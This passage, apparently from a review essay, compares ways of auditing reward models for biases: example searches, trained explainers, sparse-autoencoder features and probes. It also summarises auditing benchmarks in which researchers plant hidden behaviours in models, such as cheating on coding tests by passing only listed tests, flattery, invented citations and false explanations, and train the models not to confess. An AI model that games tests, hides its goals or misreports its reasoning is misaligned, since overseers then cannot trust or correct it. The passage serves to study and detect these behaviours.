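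The search found the triple-space bias in only one of the eleven topics where it exists. That topic was political questions, where the effect was 1.39 in this test. The search missed the bias in questions about conspiracy theories and consciousness, where the effect was strongest, at around 2.3. If anyone had proposed the attribute for those topics, it would almost certainly have survived every round.

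### Invented details

The bias most likely to matter in practice is a preference for invented details, including the sourceless quotations in the table. In one pair, a user asks whether an update to the game *Elden Ring* secretly allowed PlayStation and PC players to play together. In the original response, the assistant says it can't verify this. The rewrite adds that the game's developer "stated 'No crossplay changes.'" Another rewrite includes a denial of the story from a made-up editor-in-chief called Jane Doe.

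Wang and colleagues examined the broader attribute in a separate case study. Adding invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. For these pairs, they told the rewriting model to keep constant whether the response refuses or complies, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the reward model was only rewarding a change from a refusal to an answer. The reward model probably scores more specific answers as more helpful because it can't check the facts. That would also explain why careful selection of the training data didn't remove the preference, since people comparing two answers can't always check the facts either.

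Reinforcement learning can only reward what a chatbot writes. Chatbots almost never put three spaces between words, so training may never reinforce it, even though Skywork-Llama would reward it. Chatbots often invent details, so a bias toward invented details would be more likely to affect training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot may not learn every bias of its reward model, and they didn't train one to test this.

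### Several rounds or one?

To test whether the repeated rounds helped, Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each of which tested 320 attributes per topic. The first was the five-round search described above. The second had three rounds, with eight variations on each surviving attribute. The third had a single round, in which the language model wrote four variations on each of the 64 initial attributes before any of them had been tested.

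They scored each version by the strength and variety of the biases it found. First they discarded attributes that the judge liked more than some threshold and sorted the others by their effect on the reward, $R(A_i)$, largest first. They then turned each description into a vector $e_i$ of length 1, using a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and computed

$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1 - \max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i, e_j\rangle\Big).$$

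The dot product $\langle e_i, e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 for two descriptions that mean the same thing. An attribute that repeats a stronger one therefore adds almost nothing, and one that resembles nothing before it counts in full. (DABS stands for diversity-adjusted bias strength.)

The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then the single round. But Wang and colleagues could run each search only once, and only six topics produced any attributes to compare. They say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The most memorable finding came from a typo, so the results must vary a good deal from run to run.

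The single round may also be a weak baseline. Four variations on an untested attribute are likely to resemble it, whereas 320 proposals drawn separately from the responses might have been more varied. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds more generally that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. Compute is probably not the main issue here, though, because by Wang and colleagues' settings the five-round search makes only about a tenth more edits than the single round.

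### Recall tests

A search can find some biases and miss many others. Wang and colleagues tested for this by planting three biases in a reward model and checking whether the language model in step 2 proposed them. The biases favored attributes that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. The same reward model supplied both the reward and the judge's score. When a response had the attribute, they added a fixed amount $b$ to the reward and subtracted $b$ from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

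The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted bias. Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't rely strictly on the scores. If it proposes "starts with an affirmative filler" when the scores barely show that pattern, it may be drawing on prior knowledge that such openings are a common fault. That knowledge will help it find familiar biases but not unfamiliar ones, which are the reason for the search.

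The language model proposed the attribute most often when a good share of the sampled responses had it and a good share didn't. It seldom proposed the attribute when very few responses had it, because it gets only a handful of responses at a time and can't detect something that none of them contains.

Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The tests also cover only the first proposals, not the later rounds, which can reach attributes that no sampled response contains, as they did with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, which seems fair for biases that are common in the samples and easy to describe. The tests provide little evidence about other biases, and 13 of the 20 topics yielded nothing.

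The study also used synthetic prompts, and real users may ask for different things in different ways. Because the judge was expensive to run, Wang and colleagues tested only reward models in the Skywork-V2 series, so it is unclear whether the search would find more or fewer biases in other reward models.

### Learning to explain the scores

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar search for biases in language models that act as judges. The method perturbs responses with biases from a library, collects the judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts, and has a teacher model infer from them what else might be misleading the judge. Each new candidate bias must pass a perturbation test before it is added to the library. The method can't be used on a reward model with a scalar head, because such a model outputs only a number, without an explanation.

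He and colleagues train a separate language model to write the missing explanations. Their system, RewardExplainer, reads a prompt and two responses, and lists attributes that may have made the reward model score one above the other. They call these attributes "mechanisms", by which they mean properties of the text, such as "restates the original equation before solving it", rather than anything inside the reward model.

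In the first stage of training, GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs, and a small language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters learns to imitate them. These explanations are plausible guesses. In the second stage, the small model writes several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and He and colleagues test every mechanism with the same two edits they used on the preset attributes. Adding the mechanism to the lower-scoring response should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower the reward.

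DPO trains the explainer to prefer mechanisms that pass both tests over an equal number that do not. The trained explainer can then explain a new pair without further edits. But it has learned from only one reward model, so each new reward model needs its own explainer.

In one printed example, RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, whose solution is −1. A response that reached 24 through a faulty series of steps scored 4.81, and one that just gave 4, with a stated confidence of 95%, scored 2.39. RewardExplainer suggested that the model gives higher rewards to step-by-step solutions. Adding steps to the short response raised its reward by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its reward by 3.59. Since both answers are wrong, the steps can't have raised the reward by leading to the right one.

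He and colleagues evaluated the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three mechanisms per pair. The table shows how many mechanisms passed both tests. The last two columns are for an explainer built on Qwen3-4B, before and after the second stage of training.

| Reward model | Preset attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer, first stage | Explainer, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
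| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

The explainer's gain over GPT-4o comes from the second stage. After the first stage, it is no better than GPT-4o and sometimes clearly worse, as one would expect of a small model that imitates a larger one. The gain on RM-Mistral-7B is modest, but it held up over three training runs.

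More than half of the trained explainer's mechanisms still fail, even though the two tests count any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved the reward up or down at random, about a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests. An auditor should therefore treat the explainer as a source of good hypotheses and keep testing them with edited pairs.

He and colleagues grouped the mechanisms from 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B into 15 broader preferences. Many are reasonable, such as correcting a false premise or giving concrete examples. Some conflict, such as a preference for answering plainly with minimal digression and another for going beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Each may well hold for some prompts, much as the effect of triple spaces depends on the topic, so an auditor can't use a list like this to predict how the reward model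 would score a given answer.

### Six suspects from 50 pairs

To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered what was left. Six suspects remained. To illustrate them, He and colleagues rewrote one short answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy", in six ways:

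| Suspect | What it does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing at greater length | Repeats the figure after "In other words" |
| Polished prestige style | Uses formal or technical language to sound expert | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates what the user has just said | Opens by repeating the earlier figure of 68% |
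| Scope broadening | Adds neighbouring topics that nobody asked about | Brings in precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | Uses firmer wording than the evidence supports | "You should expect" in place of "You can expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds precise-looking ranges or confidence levels | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

These are much more specific than "length" or "confidence", and a developer could look for any of them in the training data. Quantified uncertainty is a fault when the numbers have no basis.

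The evidence that the six preferences are biases is weaker than for Wang and colleagues' ten. He and colleagues rely on people's choice between the two original responses, which differ in many ways, whereas Wang and colleagues had a judge compare edited versions. People may have rejected a formal response because it was wrong, not because of its style. Only pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people count, so only a fraction of the 50 can have contributed. Nobody has measured how large or widespread the six preferences are.

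It is also debatable how open-ended the search was. The prompt for generating explanations gives examples of possible shortcuts, such as unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence, and three of the six suspected shortcuts are close to those examples. About a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets of known reward-model faults, including the one that Bharadwaj and colleagues built. RewardExplainer isn't restricted to a list, but its training steered it towards familiar biases, and it found nothing as unexpected as triple spaces.

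### Retraining on the suspects

He and colleagues then used the suspects to correct the reward models. They found a set for each of the three models in the same way. For each suspect, they took 500 pairs from a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o add the suspect to the rejected response. They kept only the pairs where GPT-4o, in a second check, found the suspect only in the rejected response and still rated the other response better. This left 528 to 811 pairs per reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and trained each reward model further on the mixture. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

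The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, the benchmark of flawed answers that accompanied HARVE, and on JudgeBiasBench.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
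| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

The control matters because ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of each model's gain on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs made more of a difference on JudgeBiasBench, adding 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral-7B. The Skywork model barely changed on either benchmark. It may have had less to correct, since it started from a higher level and had learned from much better data. Or the 50 pairs may not have revealed what was wrong with it. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the three models' scores changed by between -1.3 and +1.7 points.

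For the two older models, adding a flaw to rejected responses works better than adding more ordinary data. The experiment can't show whether RewardExplainer was needed to choose the flaws. Most people would already think of padding, formal language and overconfidence. A second control, with pairs built from flaws people listed without the search, would have shown whether the search contributed anything to the correction.

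## Which approach has found more on comparable targets?

No published study seems to have given the same reward model to two auditors, one working from its activations and one from its scores, and counted what each found with the same effort. Several come close. He et al. cite the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but compare their explainer only with other methods that read and edit examples. Sun et al. applied SAE features to six reward models, but only to correct formatting preferences they had already named. Wang et al. planted biases to test whether their search would propose them, but they added a fixed amount to the finished score, so nothing in the activations corresponded to the biases and an internal method could not have found them.

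### Paired tests and directions in two reward models

Nadaf took both kinds of measurement on the older Skywork model and on ArmoRM, though only for attributes named in advance. Besides the concept directions, the *reward-lens* library includes a few ready-made pairs of responses, one with a suspected fault and one without. It reports Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the spread of the differences. A positive value means that the faulty version scores higher. Three of these tests roughly match a concept direction:

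| Attribute | Skywork, pairs | Skywork, direction | ArmoRM, pairs | ArmoRM, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (verbosity) | −1.13 | +0.323 | −0.02 | −0.052 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +0.261 | +2.40 | +0.062 |
| Sycophancy (agreement) | −5.82 | +0.340 | −11.92 | +0.074 |

The direction columns show alignment with the reward head. For the Skywork model, the pairs indicate that it penalises length, confidence and sycophancy, while the directions indicate that it rewards all three. Nadaf suggests the agreement direction, which has the highest alignment, as a candidate for removal from the reward head. If the pair results are right, that edit would correct a preference the model doesn't have.

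Neither measurement is reliable enough to show that the other is wrong. The length test used three pairs, and the other two tests used two each. With two pairs, Cohen's d becomes enormous whenever the two differences are similar, so −11.92 doesn't necessarily mean that ArmoRM strongly penalizes sycophancy. The directions are suspect too, since those for near-opposites like confidence and hedging both align with the Skywork reward head.

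The paired test is easier to fix, though. It measures the preference itself, so more pairs would make it reliable, and Nadaf's whole scan takes about five minutes on one GPU. If a direction mixes agreement with something else, adding examples won't separate them unless the new examples are also better matched.

### Would reading the examples have been enough?

Both approaches above started from a list of attributes. The dispute about discovery goes back to the comments under Riggs and Brinkmann's post. A reader asked whether someone looking at the same filtered examples and scores, and tinkering with prompts in the same way, would have reached the same explanations. The reader pointed out that people at AI labs already do this and found the preference for length that way.

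Riggs answered by listing some features that hadn't led to any findings, and admitted to low expectations of finding spurious features across a large dataset with the current setup. The reader asked again and described a baseline that doesn't use an SAE. Someone notices that high-scoring responses tend to be longer or to contain more thanks. They then lengthen an answer or add a thank-you, check that the score rises without good reason, and fix the training data.

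Riggs replied that features could beat this baseline because they help people form hypotheses and isolate effects. For example, someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also remove the punctuation at the end, and this reward model gives higher scores to responses that end with punctuation. An SAE can show which reward-relevant features the edit switched on or off.

Using features to isolate effects does seem helpful for confirmation. It addresses the same problem that Reber and colleagues solve by rewriting each text twice, and it could catch changes that rewriting twice misses, such as an error that appears only when the text is made negative. But it works only for differences that the features cover, and Riggs's features left part of almost every preference unexplained.

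The evidence on hypotheses is mixed. A careful reader could have found the penalty for web addresses, because URLs are much more common in the rejected responses. But the SAE also led Riggs to the bonus for "Thank you. No problem!", which a reader would probably have missed because the assistant apparently never uses that phrase in the dataset.

However, the baseline has improved since 2024. Wang and colleagues' search also tests variations of its own, which is how it found triple spaces. An SAE now has to find things that an automated search would miss, which is harder than outperforming a manual search. Riggs and Brinkmann list a baseline as future work, but they suggest other internal methods, such as linear probes trained directly on high and low rewards.

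### An SAE attempt that failed

Wang and colleagues also tried SAEs. They report in a single sentence that their initial experiments, which looked for undesirable features that raise the reward, were "not as fruitful". They still consider the approach viable and worth further study.

This is the only known case in which the same people tried both approaches to discovering reward-model biases and compared the results, even informally. Wang and colleagues don't say which SAE or layer they used, how many features they read or how long they spent, so the failure may have had a simple cause. For example, Sun and colleagues' ready-made SAEs reconstructed reward-model activations poorly after the tenth layer. If Wang and colleagues used a similar SAE, they may not have had usable features for the layers where the model computes the score.

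Still, most failed attempts go unreported. Other teams may have trained an SAE on a reward model, read a few hundred features, found nothing and moved on. If so, the published successes make SAEs look more productive than they are. The same is true of example searches, but a search that needs few resources and produces a list of measured effects is easier to finish and publish.

### What each study reported about Skywork-Llama

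Fein and colleagues studied Skywork-Llama with probes, and Wang and colleagues studied it with the example search. The table lists the preferences they reported and where the idea for each one came from.

| Preference | Reported by | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter solutions to maths problems | Fein and colleagues | Earlier work |
| Plain answers over hedged ones | Fein and colleagues | Earlier work |
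| An option's place in a list | Fein and colleagues | Earlier work on chat models |
| Agreement with the user | Fein and colleagues | Earlier work |
| The style of particular language models | Fein and colleagues | The team's own hypothesis |
| Bold text, and lists in how-to guides | Wang and colleagues | Earlier work |
| Ten narrow attributes, such as triple spaces | Wang and colleagues | The search |
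| Invented details | Wang and colleagues | Generalised from a search result |

Wang and colleagues found the formatting preferences before the search, by testing the seven formats that Zhang and colleagues had studied. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, Skywork-Llama favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

Scores gave the first evidence for every preference in the table. Fein and colleagues measured each of theirs on examples they had built or collected before turning to probes. They describe two of the five, position and style, as new for reward models, but they thought of these without the help of probes. The probes revealed just one preference, a sensible one for hedging on questions the model gets wrong, which appeared only after nulling.

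Fein and colleagues didn't attempt an internal search of Skywork-Llama, so neither study shows how many biases one would have found. The totals also depend on how finely researchers divide the biases. For example, "agreement with the user" is one broad row, while the ten attributes from the search include praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, which could count as a case of agreement with the user.

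The search could not have found some of the preferences in Fein and colleagues' rows. Wang and colleagues tell their rewriting model not to change the length much and discourage attributes that need major changes, which more or less excludes length. The search would also miss a preference for an option's place in a list, because that is a property of the question and the search covers only properties of responses. The two lists of biases therefore complement each other because the teams asked different questions, and whether they looked at activations or scores has little to do with it.

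Other work on the same model fits this pattern. The preference for stored notes about the user, described at the start, was also found through scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used SAE features from Skywork-Llama to recognise altered pairs of responses, but it didn't name an attribute that anyone could add to a response and test.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on the same set of chat models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

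An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, investigates each target. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that succeed |
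|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, prompts generated in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, prompts generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, prompts generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results together. The same techniques don't help when the agent has to write the prompts itself, so most of the gain comes from trying many different inputs.

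The SAE tool shows the agent the 50 most active features at each token of 50 generic prompts, after a language model has removed the positions where the features have no common theme. It provided little benefit on any type of target, but it helped a good deal with one target that argues against AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. This target was trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool it found it in 8, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the bulk prompting tools reached 15 of 16 on the same target, and another internal tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words, reached 14.

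Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the listed tests. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread evidence that didn't come from internal tools. When a target became peppier as a conversation continued, the agent read summaries that directly described the rising enthusiasm but diagnosed sycophancy. AuditBench therefore measures what a small language model can do with each tool, and a better investigator might learn more from the features.

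The advantage of the prompting tools also depends on how the target was trained. Bulk text completion found over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because it has the model continue a document. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

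### Predicting decisions from ten examples

In comparisons like these, an internal tool may seem to help when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking better questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and built 720 small models to control for it.

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. It follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of those facts, for example "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70". A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them falsely by citing the wrong facts, and the rest were not trained to explain them. GPT-5.1 sees ten decisions and the output of one tool, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its predictions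 match the model's decisions.

| Information given | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Ten decisions and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

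The only internal tools that helped consistently were the gradient method and relevance patching, which is a refinement of it. Differences of about 2 points are within the margin of error. SAE features never did better than the ten decisions alone, even though Zhong and colleagues first ranked the features by gradient.

They also give a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of the tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

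$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information, which here measures how much information the tool adds about the decision when everything else is already known. If $I$ is zero, the tool does not improve the best predictor.

Real auditors don't learn everything they could from the examples, so a tool can also help by drawing attention to something they overlooked. GPT-5.1 did overlook things, as a further baseline showed. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as GPT-5.1 with gradients. The program had the advantage of knowing what kind of rule to look for, but much of the gain from looking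 inside was evidently available from a good analysis of the examples.

The SAE features probably failed because they could indicate, for example, that a car was red, but not whether that affected the model's output. For one of the scenarios, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool's scores distinguished the facts in the rule from the others. Relevance patching and gradients did so with an AUC above 0.79, while SAE features were at chance. The SAEs were also ready-made for Google's original Gemma model, so they may have lacked directions for whatever the extra training had changed.

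For reward models, this result gives more support to the gradients in Riggs and Brinkmann's method than to the dictionary. But *Pando* is closer to a test of confirmation than of discovery, because the auditor chooses from ten labelled facts and each gradient therefore already has a label. In an ordinary response, a gradient can point to a token without showing what about that token matters, while a feature's label might show it.

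Relevance patching also helped most when examples were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, it led by about 10 points in the conditions without a truthful explanation, and the lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. An auditor can score many thousands of responses with a reward model, so examining the model's internals should add least in that setting.

### Two ways to read the same responses

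The remaining comparison is of the kinds of things each method finds. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences between two chat models by comparing their responses to 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model describes the differences in each pair of responses, then the descriptions are grouped and each group is summarised. In the other, a separate language model with an SAE reads all the responses, and the features that are active more often on one model's responses become hypotheses about how the models differ. This method therefore uses the SAE to analyse text, without examining the internals of the two chat models. An auditor could use either method to compare responses that a reward model scores high with those it scores low.

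The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts, but their descriptions differed in level of abstraction. When one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model's description was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. In another test, Kempf and colleagues compared a model trained on risky financial advice with its original. The trained model's average response was 68.1 tokens, down from 495.8, and only the method without an SAE detected the change.

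A second reader commented on Riggs and Brinkmann's post that the features looked very superficial, and asked whether SAEs can express only simple features or the reward model really was that crude. Riggs attributed this to the reward model. Kempf and colleagues' results suggest that the method may also be part of the cause, since their SAE described even harmful advice in terms of connecting words like "as" and "or". Superficial features can still be useful in an audit, because some of a reward model's preferences are about specific characters, such as the double asterisks that mark bold type. A language model that summarises themes could overlook these preferences.

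Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption rarely affected its responses to these prompts, so there was little in the text to find. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

These studies come from overlapping groups. Arthur Conmy co-authored this one, *AuditBench* and the search that found triple spaces. Kempf and Schrodi also worked on *AuditBench*.

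### Do planted behaviours resemble a reward model's biases?

*AuditBench* and *Pando* both rely on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that this training often also damages the model, and that the damage can change which auditing tools appear to work.

The researchers tested 80 of the *Pando* models. Compared with the original Gemma, their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7%, and a score for how natural their written reasoning looks had fallen to 46.7%. Some gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision. The researchers then planted the same rules again with DPO, which did less damage, and reran nine tools. The logit lens, a method that reads activations as predictions of the next word, improved most at recovering the rule in the models that regained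 most of their general ability. It's unclear whether SAE features would also work better in less damaged models.

Planting a fault can also make an internal audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their targets may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely. A reward model's biases probably develop diffusely. FsfairX, for example, learned its preference for bold text from a slight imbalance in ordinary comparisons.

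Wang, Bau and Wallace also planted three more realistic faults in Llama-3.1-8B, such as choosing a lower dose when a patient is Asian, and had an agent audit the 163 resulting models that showed their fault reliably enough. How much internal tools helped depended on the bias. SAE features and two other tools helped the agent find the racial bias, while steering towards honesty made it worse at finding an age bias. Without internal tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79).

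A reward model with a scalar head can't write out reasoning, continue a document, write the user's next message or finish a sentence started for it, so none of the three best tools in *AuditBench* would work on one. Only the general idea of trying many varied inputs carries over. But an outside auditor can get a graded score, which is far more informative than a yes or a no, for any text, including text that no chatbot would write.

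Auditing with internal features is also easier on a reward model. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* showed the agent which features were active on generic prompts, but the agent had no way to tell which of them affected the model's behaviour. A reward model outputs a single number, so an auditor can rank features by their effect on it. The gap between approaches in *AuditBench* could therefore be larger or smaller for reward models, and might even reverse.

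Reward models also differ from chat models because their preferences are differences between scores, so scoring the right texts can always reveal them. A chat model can encode an assumption about the user that never appears in its sampled responses. But finding the right texts for a reward model may be hopeless in some cases, such as the poisoned model described earlier. An outside auditor who doesn't know its hidden trigger could score millions of ordinary prompts without seeing its preferences reverse.

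## How can the two be combined in one audit?

An auditor who has a reward model's weights can use both activations and scores in the same audit. The auditor can look at features to find possible preferences that nobody thought to test, then use edited pairs to check whether the reward model has those preferences. The same pairs can then serve as examples for a probe. Much of this has only been proposed. The table lists four combinations and how far researchers have got with each.

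| Combination | Status |
|---|---|
| Features suggest attributes, and edited pairs test them | Riggs did this by hand; the automated version is a proposal |
| Features show what else changed in an edited pair | Proposal |
| A search finds a bias, and a probe built from its pairs removes it | Proposal, though each half has worked separately |
| An SAE describes the preference data | Carried out on several datasets |

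### Testing what the features suggest

The search that found triple spaces gets its first attributes from a language model that reads responses. An SAE could supply them instead. An auditor would rank features by their effect on the reward, have a language model describe the top few hundred, and turn each description into an editing instruction, such as "add a web address". The search could then run as before, with edited pairs, a judge and several rounds of variations.

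Riggs and Brinkmann did this without a judge and with only a few test responses per feature. Zhang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o label SARM's features but didn't turn the labels into edits. Nobody seems to have published the automated version.

There can be more than one way to edit a feature out of a response. In Riggs's example of a feature for exclamation marks, an auditor could delete the mark or replace it with a full stop, and a reward model that rewards final punctuation would score the two edits differently. The auditor should probably try both. Riggs also warns that some of the highest-ranking features are active on almost all text or reflect a few unusually large coordinates, so it makes sense to discard these first. Features for parts of the same thing, like the slashes and dots in a URL, should become a single instruction.

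Ranking features by ablation can only turn up attributes that some sampled response already has, because ablating a feature has no effect on a response where the feature is inactive. To find other attributes, an auditor could rank features by the slope alone, $\nabla_h r \cdot d_i$, which estimates how the reward would change if a little of feature $i$ were added. This would probably produce many suggestions that make no sense for the response, and the auditor would have to use the edited pairs to weed them out.

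### Checking an edit for side effects

Riggs thought the most straightforward use of SAE features was to compare two versions of a response and list the reward-relevant features that differ. With an SAE at the final layer, this is simple arithmetic. Let $T$ be the features that represent the attribute the edit was meant to change, and let $\Delta$ stand for the version with the attribute minus the version without it. Then

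$$r^{+} - r^{-} = \sum_{i \in T} \Delta f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin T} \Delta f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot \Delta\varepsilon.$$

The first sum is the intended change, the second is the side effects, and the last term is the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose an auditor lengthens an answer and the reward rises by 1.0. If features for length account for 0.2, features for final punctuation for 0.7 and the error for 0.1, most of the measured increase comes from punctuation.

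No one has tested this systematically. The auditor has to choose $T$ from the features' labels, which are often too broad or wrong. Some features also change with almost any edit, so Riggs recommends including baseline texts that the attribute shouldn't affect. One such baseline would be paraphrases by the same rewriting model that leave the attribute unchanged. Features that also change in these paraphrases reflect the rewriting model's habits. Riggs also suggests looking at several layers, but neighbouring layers contain near-duplicates of the same feature, so adding up their effects would count one change several times.

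Discarding every pair with large side effects could bias the estimate, because those side effects contribute to the change in reward. It is safer to use the list to improve the instructions to the rewriting model and then make a new set of pairs.

### Building a probe from the search's pairs

The edited pairs that a search uses to confirm a bias can also be used to build a difference-of-means probe. Wang and colleagues' final tests used about 250 edited pairs from each of three rewriting models, or roughly 750 per bias, and Fein and colleagues built their probes from a similar number. An auditor could compute the probe from two of the rewriting models' pairs, project it out, and test the corrected reward model on new prompts edited by the third. A probe that had only learned one model's editing style would fail this test.

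Both halves of this approach have worked separately, but no published study seems to have built a probe from the pairs found by an open-ended search. Fein et al. used pairs they had designed themselves to remove most of the penalty on hedging, and HARVE needed only about nine pairs per flaw. He et al. went from suspected flaws to a correction, but they retrained the reward models and didn't use a probe.

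Such a probe would inherit every flaw in the pairs. Because many of Wang and colleagues' originals are bare refusals, a probe for "advises the user to see a mental health professional" would also contain some of the difference between a refusal and a fuller reply, and nulling it would remove some of the reward for helping at all. An SAE could expose this beforehand. The average difference between the two versions' activations, which gives the probe its direction, is

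$$\overline{\Delta h} = \sum_i \overline{\Delta f_i}\, d_i + \overline{\Delta \varepsilon},$$

so a list of the average changes in feature activity is also a description of the probe.

Fein and colleagues suggest that some biases resist this kind of correction because spurious features in preference data are correlated with quality and with one another, so removing one direction may redirect the bias. Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised length. After correcting one bias, an auditor should therefore rerun the pairs for all the others. This takes little extra work because the search has already made the pairs, but it covers only biases that the search found. Nadaf proposes similar edits to the reward head, including retraining only the head or applying a small correction to it, but leaves open whether they would carry over to a chatbot trained on the edited reward.

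### A hypothetical audit of triple spaces

Skywork-Llama's preference for triple spaces on some topics is a useful test case because the size of the preference is known for each of 20 topics. Suppose an auditor didn't know about the preference and started with the model's internal features.

The auditor trains an SAE on Skywork-Llama's activations and ranks the features separately for each topic, because the effect of triple spaces averages only +0.07 over all topics. Ranking by ablation would fail because none of the sampled responses contained triple spaces. Ranking by slope could work if the SAE has a feature for runs of spaces, which is plausible if its training text included code and tables. The feature's label would probably mention indentation, so the auditor would still have to think of testing extra spaces in ordinary prose. If no such feature ranks high on any topic, the feature-based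 audit ends and only the example search remains.

If the auditor finds the feature, the next step is to make edited pairs. A program can insert the extra spaces, so both versions have exactly the same words. The auditor would drop the attribute if the reward didn't change consistently on any topic, or if the judge didn't rate the version with extra spaces as worse. Based on the published results, neither would happen.

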